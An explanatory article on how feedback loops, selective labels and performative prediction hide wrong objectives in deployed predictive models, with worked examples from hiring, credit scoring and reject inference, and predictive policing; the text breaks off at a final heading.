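# How feedback loops and performative prediction hide a wrong objective in deployed AI systems

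## How a deployed system comes to supply the evidence about itself

Organisations use predictive models to rank job applicants, estimate patients' risks and choose what to show on a screen. Once such a model is in use, people act on its outputs. Their actions change what happens or what anyone can observe, and the organisation later uses those observations to judge the model and train its successor. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs influence the data that people later use to train or evaluate it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, describes such loops as common in product recommendation and medical diagnosis but less common in weather prediction, where a forecast does not change the weather.

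A feedback loop can distort a system's accuracy figures. It can also hide that the builders chose the wrong thing to predict, which is an earlier and more basic mistake.

### The goal and the target

An imaginary firm has far more applicants than it can assess by hand. Its managers want to hire people who will do the job well. This is the intended goal, what the people who deploy a system want it to achieve. How well someone does the job is hard to measure directly, so the developers choose something they can measure, such as the rating a supervisor gives each recruit after twelve months. That rating becomes the specified objective, the measurable quantity that developers train a system to predict or optimise. It is also a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something hard to measure.

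Most specified objectives are proxies, and many serve well enough. But if supervisors give higher marks to people who resemble themselves, an objective based on those marks differs from the intended goal. This gap is called an objective mismatch. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a real case in which an algorithm for finding high-need patients used the cost of care as a proxy for need and, as a result, favoured white patients over Black patients.

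This is easy to confuse with ordinary prediction error. If the model forecasts a rating of 4 out of 5 and the supervisor gives a 2, the prediction is wrong. If the supervisor does give a 4 but the recruit is poor at the job, the prediction is accurate and the model has the wrong target. More data and better algorithms help reduce prediction error, but they don't fix a wrong target. They can even make matters worse, because a firm that forecasts biased ratings more precisely will also follow the bias more closely when it hires.

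### One turn of the loop

The loop starts with a case, here an applicant. The model takes the applicant's known features and predicts the target, which nobody can observe yet because the year of work is still to come. A decision rule then turns the prediction into an action. In the simplest form that Baumann sets out, the decision D is 1 if the prediction ŷ is above a threshold τ and 0 otherwise, so the firm hires every applicant whose prediction is above τ.

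The recruits then work for a year, perhaps with training that the firm gives only to them, and perhaps under supervisors who have seen their scores. The rejected applicants go elsewhere. The firm keeps a log, which is the deployed system's record of cases, predictions, actions and observed outcomes. The log has a row for every applicant, but only the recruits' rows ever get a rating. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" when outcomes exist only for cases that received a certain decision.

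At the end of the year, an analyst evaluates the model by comparing its predictions with the ratings, which is possible only for the complete rows. The developers then fit a new model to those same rows, so the next applicant is assessed by a model trained only on people the previous model scored highly.

The system's output can enter the record at four points along this path:

1. It settles which cases get a recorded outcome at all, as when a lender sees repayment only from the applicants it approved.
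2. It directs measurement effort, as when police find more crime in the places where a forecast sent them.
3. It changes what happens to the person, because the treatment, price or training that follows a prediction can bring about the predicted outcome or prevent it.
4. It changes how people come to behave, once they learn what the system rewards or grow used to what it offers them.

Fybish and Susnjak describe a finer classification by Pagan and colleagues, which names loops by what they run through, such as the make-up of the sample, a person's characteristics, the model's input features or the outcome. Several of these loops can operate at once, and in the hiring firm they probably would. The four points differ in a way that matters for judging evidence. Gaps in the log and uneven measurement can give a false picture of people who have not changed. When the system alters outcomes or behaviour,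 the data may be accurate and still mislead, because the system helped to cause what was recorded. Perdomo and colleagues coined the term performative prediction for predictions that change the distribution of the data or outcomes they concern, and a mathematical theory of retraining has developed around it.

### Counterfactual outcomes, AUC and calibration

A counterfactual outcome is what would have happened if a different action had been taken. Suppose the model predicts a rating of 2.8 for an applicant, and the firm rejects her because the threshold is 3. If the firm had hired her, she would have earned a 4. That 4 is her counterfactual outcome. Because the firm never observes it, the model's 1.2-point error is never counted in its average error.

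The averages usually include some version of two measures. One is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counted as half. Suppose two recruits who turned out well had scores of 0.9 and 0.7, and two who turned out badly had 0.8 and 0.6. Three of the four pairs of one good and one bad recruit are in the right order, all except 0.7 and 0.8, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

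Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives each of ten recruits a 0.7 chance of doing well and seven do, it is calibrated at that score; if only four do, it is overconfident. Calibration and AUC detect different faults. With seven successes, the model's predictions for those ten recruits are perfectly calibrated, but their AUC is 0.5 because every pair ties. Halving every score in the earlier example would change the model's calibration but not its AUC.

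Both formulas take the recorded outcome as given, and neither has a term for the blank rows or the intended goal. A model can therefore have an AUC of 0.95 against supervisors' ratings even if those ratings are a poor measure of good work.

### Merton's bank

The underlying idea is much older than machine learning. The sociologist Merton (1948) named it in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, defining it as an initially false view of a situation that evokes new behaviour, which then makes the view come true. His example is the fictitious Last National Bank, which in 1932 is sound and holds a large share of its resources in liquid form. When a rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors queue to withdraw their savings. The queue alarms more depositors, and within two days the withdrawals have made the bank insolvent.

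Robert Merton wrote that a self-fulfilling prophecy leads to a "reign of error", because the prophet will cite the actual course of events as proof of having been right from the start. The events are real, but they don't prove that the prophet was right.

Merton applied the idea mainly to race relations in the United States. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, claiming that Black workers were strikebreakers. After the First World War, thousands of Black workers who were out of work and shut out of the unions took jobs that employers offered during strikes, and the unionists cited this as proof. But it was equally consistent with the belief that Black workers were hostile to unions and the belief that exclusion drove them to strikebreaking. To separate the two, Merton looked at industries where unions had since admitted Black workers, and reported that strikebreaking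 by them had virtually disappeared there. He gives this finding in one sentence without figures, so it is weak evidence, but the method is exactly right because it checks what happened when unions took the action that the unionists had not.

A footnote in the essay covers the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so that the predicted event does not happen. In current terms, a self-fulfilling prediction makes its own outcome more likely, and a self-defeating one makes it less likely. A self-fulfilling prediction in this broader sense need not start out false. Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, argues for also counting as self-fulfilling those predictions that would have come true anyway, provided that acting on them shaped how they came true. Her reason is that they are hard to tell apart in hindsight from predictions that created their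 own outcome. Neither kind produces an error signal for evaluation, because both come true.

Other scholars kept rediscovering the idea and giving it new names. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Analytical Sociology*, lists Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect" and Barnes's "bootstrapped induction" among them.

A prediction can make itself come true even if nobody believes it, because the act of predicting can physically change the outcome. Merton held that self-fulfilling prophecies are peculiar to human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not move the comet. *Why Bother with Experiments?* (Hogarth, 1985) gives an example that doesn't depend on belief. It retells Lewis Thomas's story of a celebrated New York physician of the early twentieth century who diagnosed typhoid by feeling patients' tongues. He went from bed to bed, handling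 one tongue after another, and a week or so later his diagnoses proved correct because he had spread the disease with his fingers. Every confirmed case added to his reputation.

### Why experience breeds confidence

Merton explained how a false belief can become true. In a 1978 article, the psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth noted that people placed great confidence in their judgment, even though research had found a substantial lack of predictive ability in experts and nonexperts alike, with zero validity in some clinical settings. They argued that this confidence persists, and the judgment stays poor, because experience gives people misleading feedback in many tasks.

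Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) summarise the argument in *Behavioral Decision Theory*. When people act on a judgment, they usually don't see what would have happened in the cases they rejected. For example, nobody learns how rejected job applicants would have performed. The outcomes they do see depend on the quality of the judgment, but also on the base rate (how many candidates would succeed anyway), the selection ratio (what share of them the judge accepts) and the effects of the action itself.

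Suppose 70 of every 100 applicants would do a job well, and a manager with no ability to tell them apart picks 20. On average, 14 succeed. If the firm's training helps half of the other six succeed, the manager sees 17 successes in 20 and concludes that he is good at choosing people. Of the 80 he turned away, 56 would have done well even without the training, but he never sees how they would have performed. Einhorn and Hogarth built a formal model of this process, in which outcomes depend on task variables like these as well as the validity of the judgment. They found that people can become and remain overconfident in poor judgment under a wide range of conditions. Einhorn later used the term "outcome-irrelevant learning structures" for such situations, in which good results keep coming but carry little or no information about whether the rule behind them is any good.

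The errors that survive also tend to be underestimates. A manager who hires an applicant he overrated discovers the mistake, but he doesn't find out if he underrated someone he rejected. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) formally analyzes this asymmetry, known as the Hot Stove Effect. Learners who pursue what they rate highly and avoid what they rate badly correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. The bias persists even when learners still choose the low-rated option, but less often.

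### The waiter

In Einhorn and Hogarth's best-known example, a waiter in a busy restaurant believes he can tell which diners will tip well, and he gives them better service. If service affects tips, the diners he neglects tip less, and his predictions come true.

The table gives invented figures for two versions of the restaurant, with tips as a percentage of the bill. In restaurant A, everyone tips by the service alone, so the waiter's judgment of who is generous is worthless. In restaurant B, his judgment is sound, because the diners he marks as generous are generous and the others leave 10% however well he serves them.

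| Waiter's expectation | Service | Tip in A | Tip in B | Does he observe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | Good | 20% | 20% | Yes |
| Poor | Poor | 10% | 10% | Yes |
| Generous | Poor | 10% | 15% | No |
| Poor | Good | 20% | 10% | No |

His log is the same in both restaurants. Every diner he expected to be generous left 20% and every other diner left 10%, so his ranking has an AUC of 1 whether or not he can judge character. Another year of tips collected in the same way would not help. He needs the evidence in the bottom two rows, which is what the diners he expected to tip poorly would have left after good service and what the diners he expected to be generous would have left after bad service.

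The example also separates the two errors from the start of the section. In restaurant A the waiter predicts each diner's tip without error, but the tip is the wrong quantity to predict. His goal is income, and to earn more from limited attention he needs to know how much good service adds to the tip at each table. In A it adds 10 points everywhere, so his favouritism gains him nothing, and he gives up half the possible tip at every table he neglects. In B it adds 5 points at the generous tables and nothing at the others, so his habit is the right one.

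Einhorn and Hogarth describe the experiment that would settle it, in which the waiter gives poor service to some diners he expects to tip well and good service to some he expects to tip badly. Later writers call this exploration, which means deliberately taking some actions one would not otherwise choose in order to see their outcomes. If he swaps the service at one table of each kind, with equal bills, then in restaurant A he loses 10 points at one table and gains 10 at the other, while in restaurant B he loses 5 and gains nothing. So in this example the test costs him money only if he was right, which is what a confident waiter expects. Einhorn and Hogarth thought this dilemma was common, and they doubted that people who understood it would choose to learn.

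## Lending: outcomes recorded only for approved applicants

A bank's records have the same gap as the hiring firm's, because they show repayment only for approved applicants. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that such selective labels also occur elsewhere. Judges learn about reoffending only from defendants they release before trial, and doctors get a definitive diagnosis only for patients they test.

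*The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) reanalyses the records of a German bank that received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000. Of those 4,000 borrowers, 169 defaulted, a rate of 4.2%. The bank had used a scorecard, a formula that turns an applicant's characteristics (13 in this case) into a single score, to decline the people it judged most likely to default. The 4.2% rate doesn't show that the scorecard works, although a manager might read it that way. Checking would require knowing how many of all 9,780 applicants would have defaulted, and the records barely narrow that number down because they include outcomes only for the accepted applicants.

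### From the borrowers to everyone who applied

The default rate among all applicants is a weighted average of two rates. If the bank accepts a share *a* of applicants, then

d = a · d_A + (1 − a) · d_R

where d_A is the default rate among accepted applicants and d_R is the rate the rejected ones would have had if the bank had lent to them. The bank knows that *a* is 0.409 and d_A is 0.042. It has no observation at all of d_R, and every value from 0 to 1 fits its records equally well.

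If all 5,780 rejected applicants would have repaid, the default rate across the 9,780 applications is 1.7% (169 defaults). If all of them would have defaulted, it is 60.8% (5,949 defaults). These are the worst-case bounds, and the repayment records give no reason to prefer one figure in that range over another.

Both ends of the range are far-fetched. The bank's scorecard probably works, in which case the people it rejected are worse risks than the people it accepted, and the true rate is above 4.2%. But this reasoning relies on the scorecard having some skill, which is what the manager wanted to check. Even with that assumption, the range runs from 4.2% to 60.8%.

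A longer record would not narrow the range either, because its width is 1 − a, the share of applicants the bank turned away. Bücker also examines the 2014 records of Lending Club, an American peer-to-peer lending company. It received 1,839,397 applications, funded 223,102 of them and recorded 41,161 defaults, which is 18.4% of the funded loans. By the same arithmetic, the default rate among all its applicants could be anywhere from 2.2% to 90.1%. Lending Club had 188 times as many applications as the German bank, but its range is wider because it funded only 12% of them.

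The width of the bounds also differs between groups of applicants, which matters when judging whether a lender treats two groups fairly. The German bank accepted 63.4% of its existing customers but only 6.5% of new ones, so the bounds are 36.6 percentage points apart for existing customers and 93.5 for new ones. Even if the accepted members of both groups defaulted at the same rate, that would not show that the groups were equally creditworthy, or that the bank was right to treat them so differently.

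Analysts usually narrow the range with an assumption, most commonly that applicants with the same recorded characteristics would default at the same rate whether or not the bank accepted them. They can then use each accepted applicant to represent similar people the bank rejected, giving more weight to the types it seldom accepted. In the German data, a few people get very large weights. One borrower counts for 307 applicants, and Bücker calculates that the weighted records carry only about as much information as 342 equally weighted cases. If the bank had applied a strict cut-off, this method would not work for applicants below it, because there would be no borrowers there to weight.

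### Retraining on the borrowers alone

So far the problem is ignorance about a single batch of applications, but retraining can turn that ignorance into confident error. Valdrighi and colleagues prove this (Proposition 3.1) with a small example in which every applicant would repay.

One in ten applicants has x = 1, and the rest have x = −1. The model has a single parameter θ, which ranges from 0 to a limit B. It gives each applicant a score of θx and predicts that they will repay with probability σ(θx) = 1/(1 + e^(−θx)). The bank lends whenever the score is at least 0, so for any θ above 0 it lends to applicants with x = 1 and rejects the rest. The training loss is the usual log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

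If the developers could see everyone's outcome, the average loss would be 0.9·log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1·log(1 + e^(−θ)). Its slope is σ(θ) − 0.1, which is positive over the whole permitted range, so the best choice is θ = 0. At that value every score is 0 and the bank lends to everyone. But the developers see only the borrowers, for whom the loss is log(1 + e^(−θ)). This loss falls as θ rises, so retraining raises θ to B.

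With a limit of B = 4 and a starting value of 1, the figures come out like this:

| θ | Predicted chance of repayment, x = 1 | Predicted chance of repayment, x = −1 | Average loss, borrowers | Average loss, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first model) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 1.21 |
| 4 (after retraining) | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 3.62 |
| 0 (best on full data) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

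After retraining, everything the bank can measure improves. The loss on its borrowers falls from 0.31 to 0.02. Calibration among them also improves, because they all repay and their predicted chance of repaying rises from 0.73 to 0.98. But the loss over the whole population triples, because the retrained model gives nine applicants in ten a 2% chance of repaying loans they would certainly have repaid.

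The example is contrived. Its model has no constant term, so it can raise its prediction for one type of applicant only by lowering it for the other. That is why even the best model on the full data predicts a 50% chance of repayment for people who are certain to repay. With a constant term, the borrowers' data would leave the rejected type's score undetermined instead of forcing it down. The proposition shows that retraining contains no safeguard against errors of this size, and that they can arise without anyone changing their behaviour, since the applicants are the same in every round. It doesn't show that real lenders make errors this large.

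Some evidence also comes from real repayment data. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025), in *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, simulated a bank that first trains a model on the outcomes of a random sample of customers. The bank then draws new applicants, lends to those the model predicts will repay, adds their outcomes to its data and retrains the model. The researchers had outcomes for everyone, including the applicants the simulated bank rejected, so they could compare its model with an "oracle" trained on all the data.

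As the cycle went on, accuracy slipped a little, while precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives that the model finds) both rose. Scarone and Baeza-Yates call this an illusion, because an observer would think the system was improving while the gaps in its data grew. Their three data sets, from Taiwan, China and the United States, are limited because they record only people who had received credit, so a real lender had already accepted everyone the simulated bank rejected. Applicants whom real lenders refuse could well differ more from borrowers than the people rejected in the simulation did.

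### Training against the worst case

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a retraining method that accounts for the missing outcomes of rejected applicants. For borrowers, it uses the ordinary loss on the recorded outcome. For a rejected applicant, it assumes only that the true chance of repayment lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and it uses the value in that interval that gives the model the highest loss.

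Suppose the model gives a rejected applicant a 20% chance of repaying, and the limits on the true probability are 50% and 90%. The loss would be 1.61 if the applicant repaid and 0.22 if not. The expected loss changes linearly with the true probability, so its maximum must be at one end of the interval, here 1.47 at 90%. The method replaces this maximum with a smooth upper bound, the loss for default plus log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ)), where l and u are the lower and upper limits and Δ is the loss for repayment minus the loss for default. Standard optimisation methods can handle this smooth function.

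When nobody knows anything about the rejected applicants, the limits are 0 and 1, and the method pulls their predicted chances towards 50%. In the two-type example, the formula with those limits gives θ of about 0.11, compared with 4 from ordinary retraining and a correct value of 0. This removes the false certainty, but the bank still rejects nine applicants in ten because their scores are still just below the cut-off. The method gathers no evidence about those applicants, so the next round of retraining gives 0.11 again.

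The worst-case update is more useful when the limits are narrower. For a model of this general kind, the distance between one worst-case update and the update with full data is at most a constant times the average gap between the limits, u − l, over all applicants, with the gap counted as zero for borrowers. With limits of 0 and 1, that average is the share of applicants rejected, which also set the width of the German bank's bounds.

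Valdrighi and colleagues narrow the limits by assuming that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying. A constant, L_x, sets the most that the chance can change per unit of difference between two applicants. For example, if the chance can change by at most 2 percentage points per point of credit score, and 90% of borrowers with a score of 60 repay, then a rejected applicant with a score of 50 has at least a 70% chance of repaying. For an applicant with a score of 10, the chance could differ by up to 100 percentage points, so the assumption rules out nothing.

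The bank can't determine the constant L_x from its borrowers' records alone, because two models of who repays can make the same predictions for every borrower and completely different ones for people below the cut-off. The bank needs outside knowledge, or it has to approve some applicants at random.

The researchers tested their method in a simulated lending market built from American credit-score data, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. Given the correct constant, 0.15, it ended closer than the other methods they compared to the model that retraining with everyone's outcomes would have produced. That model was performatively stable, meaning it was the best fit to the data its own deployment produces. A rival method that pooled borrowers from three successive rounds did almost exactly as badly as retraining on the latest borrowers alone. When the researchers instead estimated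 the constant from 2,000 randomly approved applicants, they got 0.287, nearly twice the true value, but the loss rose by only 0.001. That is encouraging for the method, though it comes from one simulated market in which the researchers had written the rule for who repays.

### Reject inference

Lenders have a more direct remedy called reject inference. They guess the outcomes for rejected applicants, then train on those guesses as if they were real outcomes. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) describes reject inference as typically the final stage in building a scorecard.

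Any such guess needs an assumption about people whom the lender has never observed. MathWorks, in the documentation for its credit-scoring software, works through an example in which 75% of rejected applicants are bad risks. It attributes this figure to general industry practice and calls it a subjective evaluation. For the German bank, the choice of assumption settles the answer almost single-handedly:

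| Assumed default rate among the 5,780 rejected | Resulting rate among all 9,780 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.7% |
| 4.2%, as among borrowers | 4.2% |
| 8.5%, twice the borrowers' rate | 6.7% |
| 75% | 46.1% |
| 100% | 60.8% |

More elaborate methods take the guesses from a model, usually one trained on the borrowers. Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025) write in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* that traditional approaches often assume the behaviour of borrowers can be extrapolated to rejected applicants, even though the two populations may differ. Their own method first labels only the rejected applicants who most resemble the known cases, then repeats the process from there. This is more cautious, but it helps least with the applicants who are least like any borrower, who are also the ones the lender knows least about.

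When a model's predictions are used to fill in missing outcomes, the model can also end up being tested against its own predictions. In the two-type example, the first model gives applicants of the rejected type a 27% chance of repaying. If the developers therefore record them all as defaulters and add them to the training data, the model's classifications match every label in the enlarged data set. Measured against the true outcomes, the model classifies only one applicant in ten correctly and identifies only a tenth of those who would repay.

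Researchers have long disputed whether reject inference helps in practice. *Reject Inference* (2025) describes one camp that attributes any benefit to pure chance and another that reports moderate gains. To settle the dispute, researchers need to know whether rejected applicants would have repaid, and few lenders have that data. Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues, several of them at the lender Kreditech, had data that included an unbiased sample of both accepted and rejected applicants. In *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), they used it to test a method that labels rejected applicants in stages, with one training procedure for the labelling and another for the final scoring model. The method outperformed earlier kinds of reject inference.

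Five years later, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, tested an improved version on data from a randomised trial, which represented the full population of would-be borrowers. They reached a less favourable conclusion, that reject inference is a hard problem with only modest potential to improve a scorecard. Correcting the evaluation for the missing outcomes was much more promising, and raised profit by about 8% in one result. I would give this study more weight than the others here because no scorecard had filtered the loans in its test data. It also suggests that lenders may lose more by misjudging how good their models are than by training them on incomplete data.

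Repeated retraining is a harsher test of reject inference than a single comparison. Bücker reports that Scarone and Baeza-Yates, in their 2026 paper *The Illusion of Improvement*, found that reject inference can raise accuracy over a retraining cycle while recall collapses. This can happen when one outcome is much more common than the other. If ten of 100 applicants would default, a model that flags 16 people as defaulters and is right about six of them has an accuracy of 86% and a recall of 60%. If the model instead flagged nobody, its accuracy would rise to 90% and its recall would fall to zero.

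In the 2025 simulation, where the bank trained on its borrowers without guessing any labels, the pattern was reversed: accuracy slipped and recall rose. A lender therefore can't identify the problem from its effect on one familiar metric. *Balancing Performance and Inclusion*, which tests the Ribeiro and Raimundo approach on a large lending data set, finds a trade-off between standard predictive accuracy and a measure designed for reject inference. The choice of metric can therefore determine which method ranks best.

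### Why a good scorecard leaves little to check it with

Statisticians can also estimate how strongly the bank's decisions depended on creditworthiness, instead of assuming it, if they have a shadow variable. This is a recorded characteristic that helps predict default but plays no part in acceptance once default and the other characteristics are held fixed. Suppose that people who move house often are more likely to default, and that the bank ignores moves. If frequent movers are still rarer among borrowers than among otherwise similar applicants, the bank must have been screening out future defaulters by other means. The size of the gap indicates how strong that screening was.

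A 2013 analysis of the German data, which Bücker co-wrote, used months at the current address in this way. The bank's decisions showed no sign of depending on this variable. Bücker now finds that it hardly predicts default either. Its test statistic is 0.33, and he looks for at least 10. The 2013 estimate implied that a good risk's odds of acceptance were 939 times those of a bad risk. His new 95% range for that figure runs from about 1.6 to about 630,000, and he does not claim that the range is as reliable as "95%" implies.

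The application form offered no better candidate for a shadow variable. Of its 13 characteristics, only the credit bureau score predicted default strongly enough to pass Bücker's test, and it was also among the strongest influences on acceptance. Bücker proves that this problem is general. Suppose the bank's decisions depend on applicants' characteristics only through a score that predicts default as well as that type of scorecard can. Then any characteristic that improves the prediction also changes the score, and with it the chance of acceptance, so it cannot be a shadow variable. A characteristic that doesn't change the score adds nothing to the scorecard's prediction of default. So when a bank makes full use of its application form, the only characteristics left for checking its scorecard are those related to default in a way the scorecard can't represent, such as one that raises risk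 at both extremes when the formula allows only straight-line effects.

An analyst who neither fully trusts the borrowers' data nor assumes the worst case can ask how much hidden selection it would take to overturn a finding. Bücker does this for nine scorecard coefficients that look statistically significant among the bank's accepted existing customers. He allows for a good risk having been up to 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as a bad one with the same recorded characteristics, which could happen if, say, staff noticed something that the form did not record. Only the coefficient for the lowest class of credit bureau score then keeps a definite sign in its 95% confidence set. Three of the nine lose theirs even with no hidden selection, because the analysis now covers all existing customers who applied, not only those accepted. He regards these confidence sets as a sensitivity analysis,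 with some of their assumptions unverified.

### What a low default rate leaves out

Two gaps are easy to confuse in lending. The developers train the model on defaults among the people the bank approved, but the bank wants to know whether a new applicant would repay a loan. Repayment, in turn, differs from the wider aim it serves, such as profit or, for a public lender or a regulator, getting credit to people who can make good use of it.

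Missing outcomes cause the first gap. A bank could close it by lending to everyone for a year, but that would be very expensive. Otherwise, the feedback loop hides the gap because the bank, like the hiring firm, never sees how the applicants it underrated would have turned out.

The second gap is the objective mismatch in the strict sense, and it would remain even if the data were complete. Imagine a bank that earns €200 on each loan that is repaid and loses €1,000 on each default. It lends to 1,000 people, 100 of whom default, and makes €80,000. The next year it has the same applicants but lends only to the 500 with the best scores, of whom 20 default. Its default rate falls from 10% to 4%, which makes the new cut-off look successful, but its profit also falls, to €76,000. The bank avoided 80 defaults but gave up 420 loans that would have been repaid, and those loans were worth slightly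 more than the losses it avoided. The bank can see its own profit, so this gap isn't completely hidden. But it can't tell from the second year's records that the 500 people it turned away would have brought in another €4,000, so it could just as easily attribute the lower profit to a slow year.

Society's interest is harder still to read from the records. Scarone and Baeza-Yates put a simple version of it into a formula:

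social cost = c_FN · FN + c_FP · FP

FP is the number of people who received a loan and did not repay it, FN is the number who were refused and would have repaid, and each c is the cost of one kind of mistake. For some of the models they tested, choosing the cut-off with the lowest social cost instead of the highest accuracy reduced accuracy by less than 1.3%, so a lender might be able to pursue the broader aim with little loss of accuracy. But they could calculate the social cost only because they had everyone's outcome. The German bank knows that its FP is 169, but its FN could be anything from 0 to 5,780. If both kinds of mistake cost one unit, the social cost of its decisions is between 169 and 5,949.

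Even that formula treats repayment as all that matters. It counts a loan as a success even if the borrower fell behind on rent to repay it, and a refusal as correct if the applicant would have defaulted, whatever they then did to find the money. To learn about either, a bank would have to follow people after its own records end.

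## Policing: crime recorded where the forecast sends officers

A police force has some record of crime in every neighbourhood, whereas a bank has no repayment record for the people it refuses. But the police record depends partly on how hard officers look. Suppose two streets have the same amount of drug dealing, and officers spend four hours a day on one and one hour on the other. If they notice dealing at the same hourly rate on both, they will record four times as much on the first street, so a comparison based on these records will be wrong even though every entry is true.

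Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, distinguish two kinds of entry in such a log. Discovered incidents are crimes that officers observe where a forecast has sent them. Reported incidents are crimes that residents report, for instance by calling the emergency number. The forecast directly affects which incidents are discovered, while Ensign and colleagues treat reported incidents as outside the loop.

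Neither discovered nor reported incidents are a plain count of crime. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, describes how arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose in New York from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, after the police changed their enforcement strategy. Residents' reports are also incomplete, since American survey data from 1973 to 2005 show that victims told the police about only 40% of nonlethal violent incidents and 32% of property crimes. Reporting can also respond to policing. Isaac cites a study of 26 American cities in which a 10% increase in officers per head was associated with a 1.54% rise in the reporting rate for household thefts. In another study he cites, residents of minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat a man named Frank Jude. Reported incidents are therefore less exposed to the feedback loop than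 discovered ones, but policing can still affect them.

### PredPol

PredPol, an American company later called Geolitica, sold software that forecasts where crime will occur, and its makers published the algorithm. It divides a city into small boxes and gives each one a rate of expected incidents:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the box's background rate, and the sum runs over its past incidents, which occurred at times tᵢ. The formula comes from the study of earthquakes, where one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. Each incident immediately raises the rate by θω, and the increase then fades at a speed set by ω. In total, each incident adds θ to the expected number of later incidents.

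For example, with a background rate of 0.05 incidents a day, θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.1, a burglary today raises the rate to 0.07, and half of that increase is gone after a week. Each day the police send officers to the boxes with the highest rates, and any incidents the force logs there enter the sum.

Ensign and colleagues point out that this formula forecasts where incidents will be recorded, not where crimes will happen. Its specified objective is to predict recorded incidents, while the intended goal is presumably to reduce crime. Even a perfect record of crime would not fully close that gap, because the place with the most crime may not be the place where a patrol prevents the most.

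### The Oakland simulation

Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested PredPol's published algorithm on drug crime in Oakland, California, in their 2016 article *To Predict and Serve?*. They chose drug crime because health surveys measure drug use without relying on the police. They combined a synthetic population of Oakland, matched to census data, with a national survey to estimate how many residents of each area used drugs. Then they ran the algorithm on the city's police records of drug crime and noted which areas it would have targeted each day.

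The police records and the survey estimates of drug use gave very different maps. Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016) reports that the police had recorded 200 times more drug arrests in West Oakland and around International Boulevard than elsewhere. According to an American Mathematical Society article, the algorithm would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, and people in neither group at one and a half times the rate of white people. Estimated drug use was similar in all three groups, and slightly higher among white people, at just over 15%.

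The simulation so far assumed that patrols added nothing to the record, so these results did not require a feedback loop. The algorithm carried forward the pattern of past enforcement. When Lum and Isaac added arrests in the areas it targeted, its forecasts for those areas rose further. That rise follows almost directly from adding the arrests, because the formula raises a box's rate after every new incident. The simulation shows what happens if patrols produce extra entries, but not how many they would have produced in Oakland.

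Lum answered several objections in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), where she worked. Some critics said that PredPol uses crime reports, not arrests. She replied that the Oakland data included all logged drug incidents, whether or not they led to an arrest. Others said that people don't always take drugs where they live, which would make the survey estimates a poor map of drug crime. She answered that about 65% of the incidents were for possession, and that research places most drug use indoors, in homes or at social gatherings. That makes the comparison reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much of the gap between the maps is due to policing.

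A third objection, which Lum accepted, was that PredPol did not predict drug crime. She said that she and Isaac had chosen drug crime because an outside measure of it existed, and that they meant the argument to apply to any model trained on police records. The argument about feedback also doesn't depend on the survey estimates, because even a representative police record would become unrepresentative once patrols began adding to it.

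### Two areas and one officer

Ensign and colleagues modelled that argument mathematically. In their model, one officer visits either area A or area B each day. An urn of red and black balls represents the log, and the share of red balls is A's share of logged incidents. Each morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and goes to A if it is red or B if it is black. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The model is generous to the police because it assumes that the officer discovers crime at the true rate in both areas.

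If the two areas have equal crime rates, each should get 50% of visits, but the urn does not tend toward that split. Area A's long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, so one city might settle at 20% and an identical one at 85%.

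Starting with more historical data makes the urn model's result less random, but not more accurate. In Oakland, the two areas with the most recorded drug incidents had 609 and 379. If an urn starts with those numbers and the true rates are equal, the first area's share settles at about 62% instead of 50%, however long officers keep collecting data. The standard deviation of that share is only 1.5 percentage points.

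With unequal rates, the outcome is more extreme. Suppose a visit to A has a 10% chance of finding a crime and a visit to B an 11% chance. If the officer splits the visits equally, 52.4% of the discoveries come from B, which is the correct share. But the officer then visits B slightly more often, so an even larger share of the next discoveries comes from B, and the cycle repeats. Ensign and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, B ends up with all the visits.

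The proof describes the limit, which can take extremely long to approach. If two areas this similar start with equal counts, the average drift is so slow that A's own count would have to grow about 3.5 billion-fold before B held 90% of the log. A shorter memory speeds this up because old incidents stop counting toward each area's share. PredPol has a limited memory, so Ensign and colleagues also simulated urns in which each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day. They used the Oakland starting counts and daily rates of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents, estimated from drug use. The correct share for the first area is 3.69 / (3.69 + 2.82), or 56.7%, but over 1,000 simulated days the model converged to sending the officer there every time.

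### Adding residents' reports

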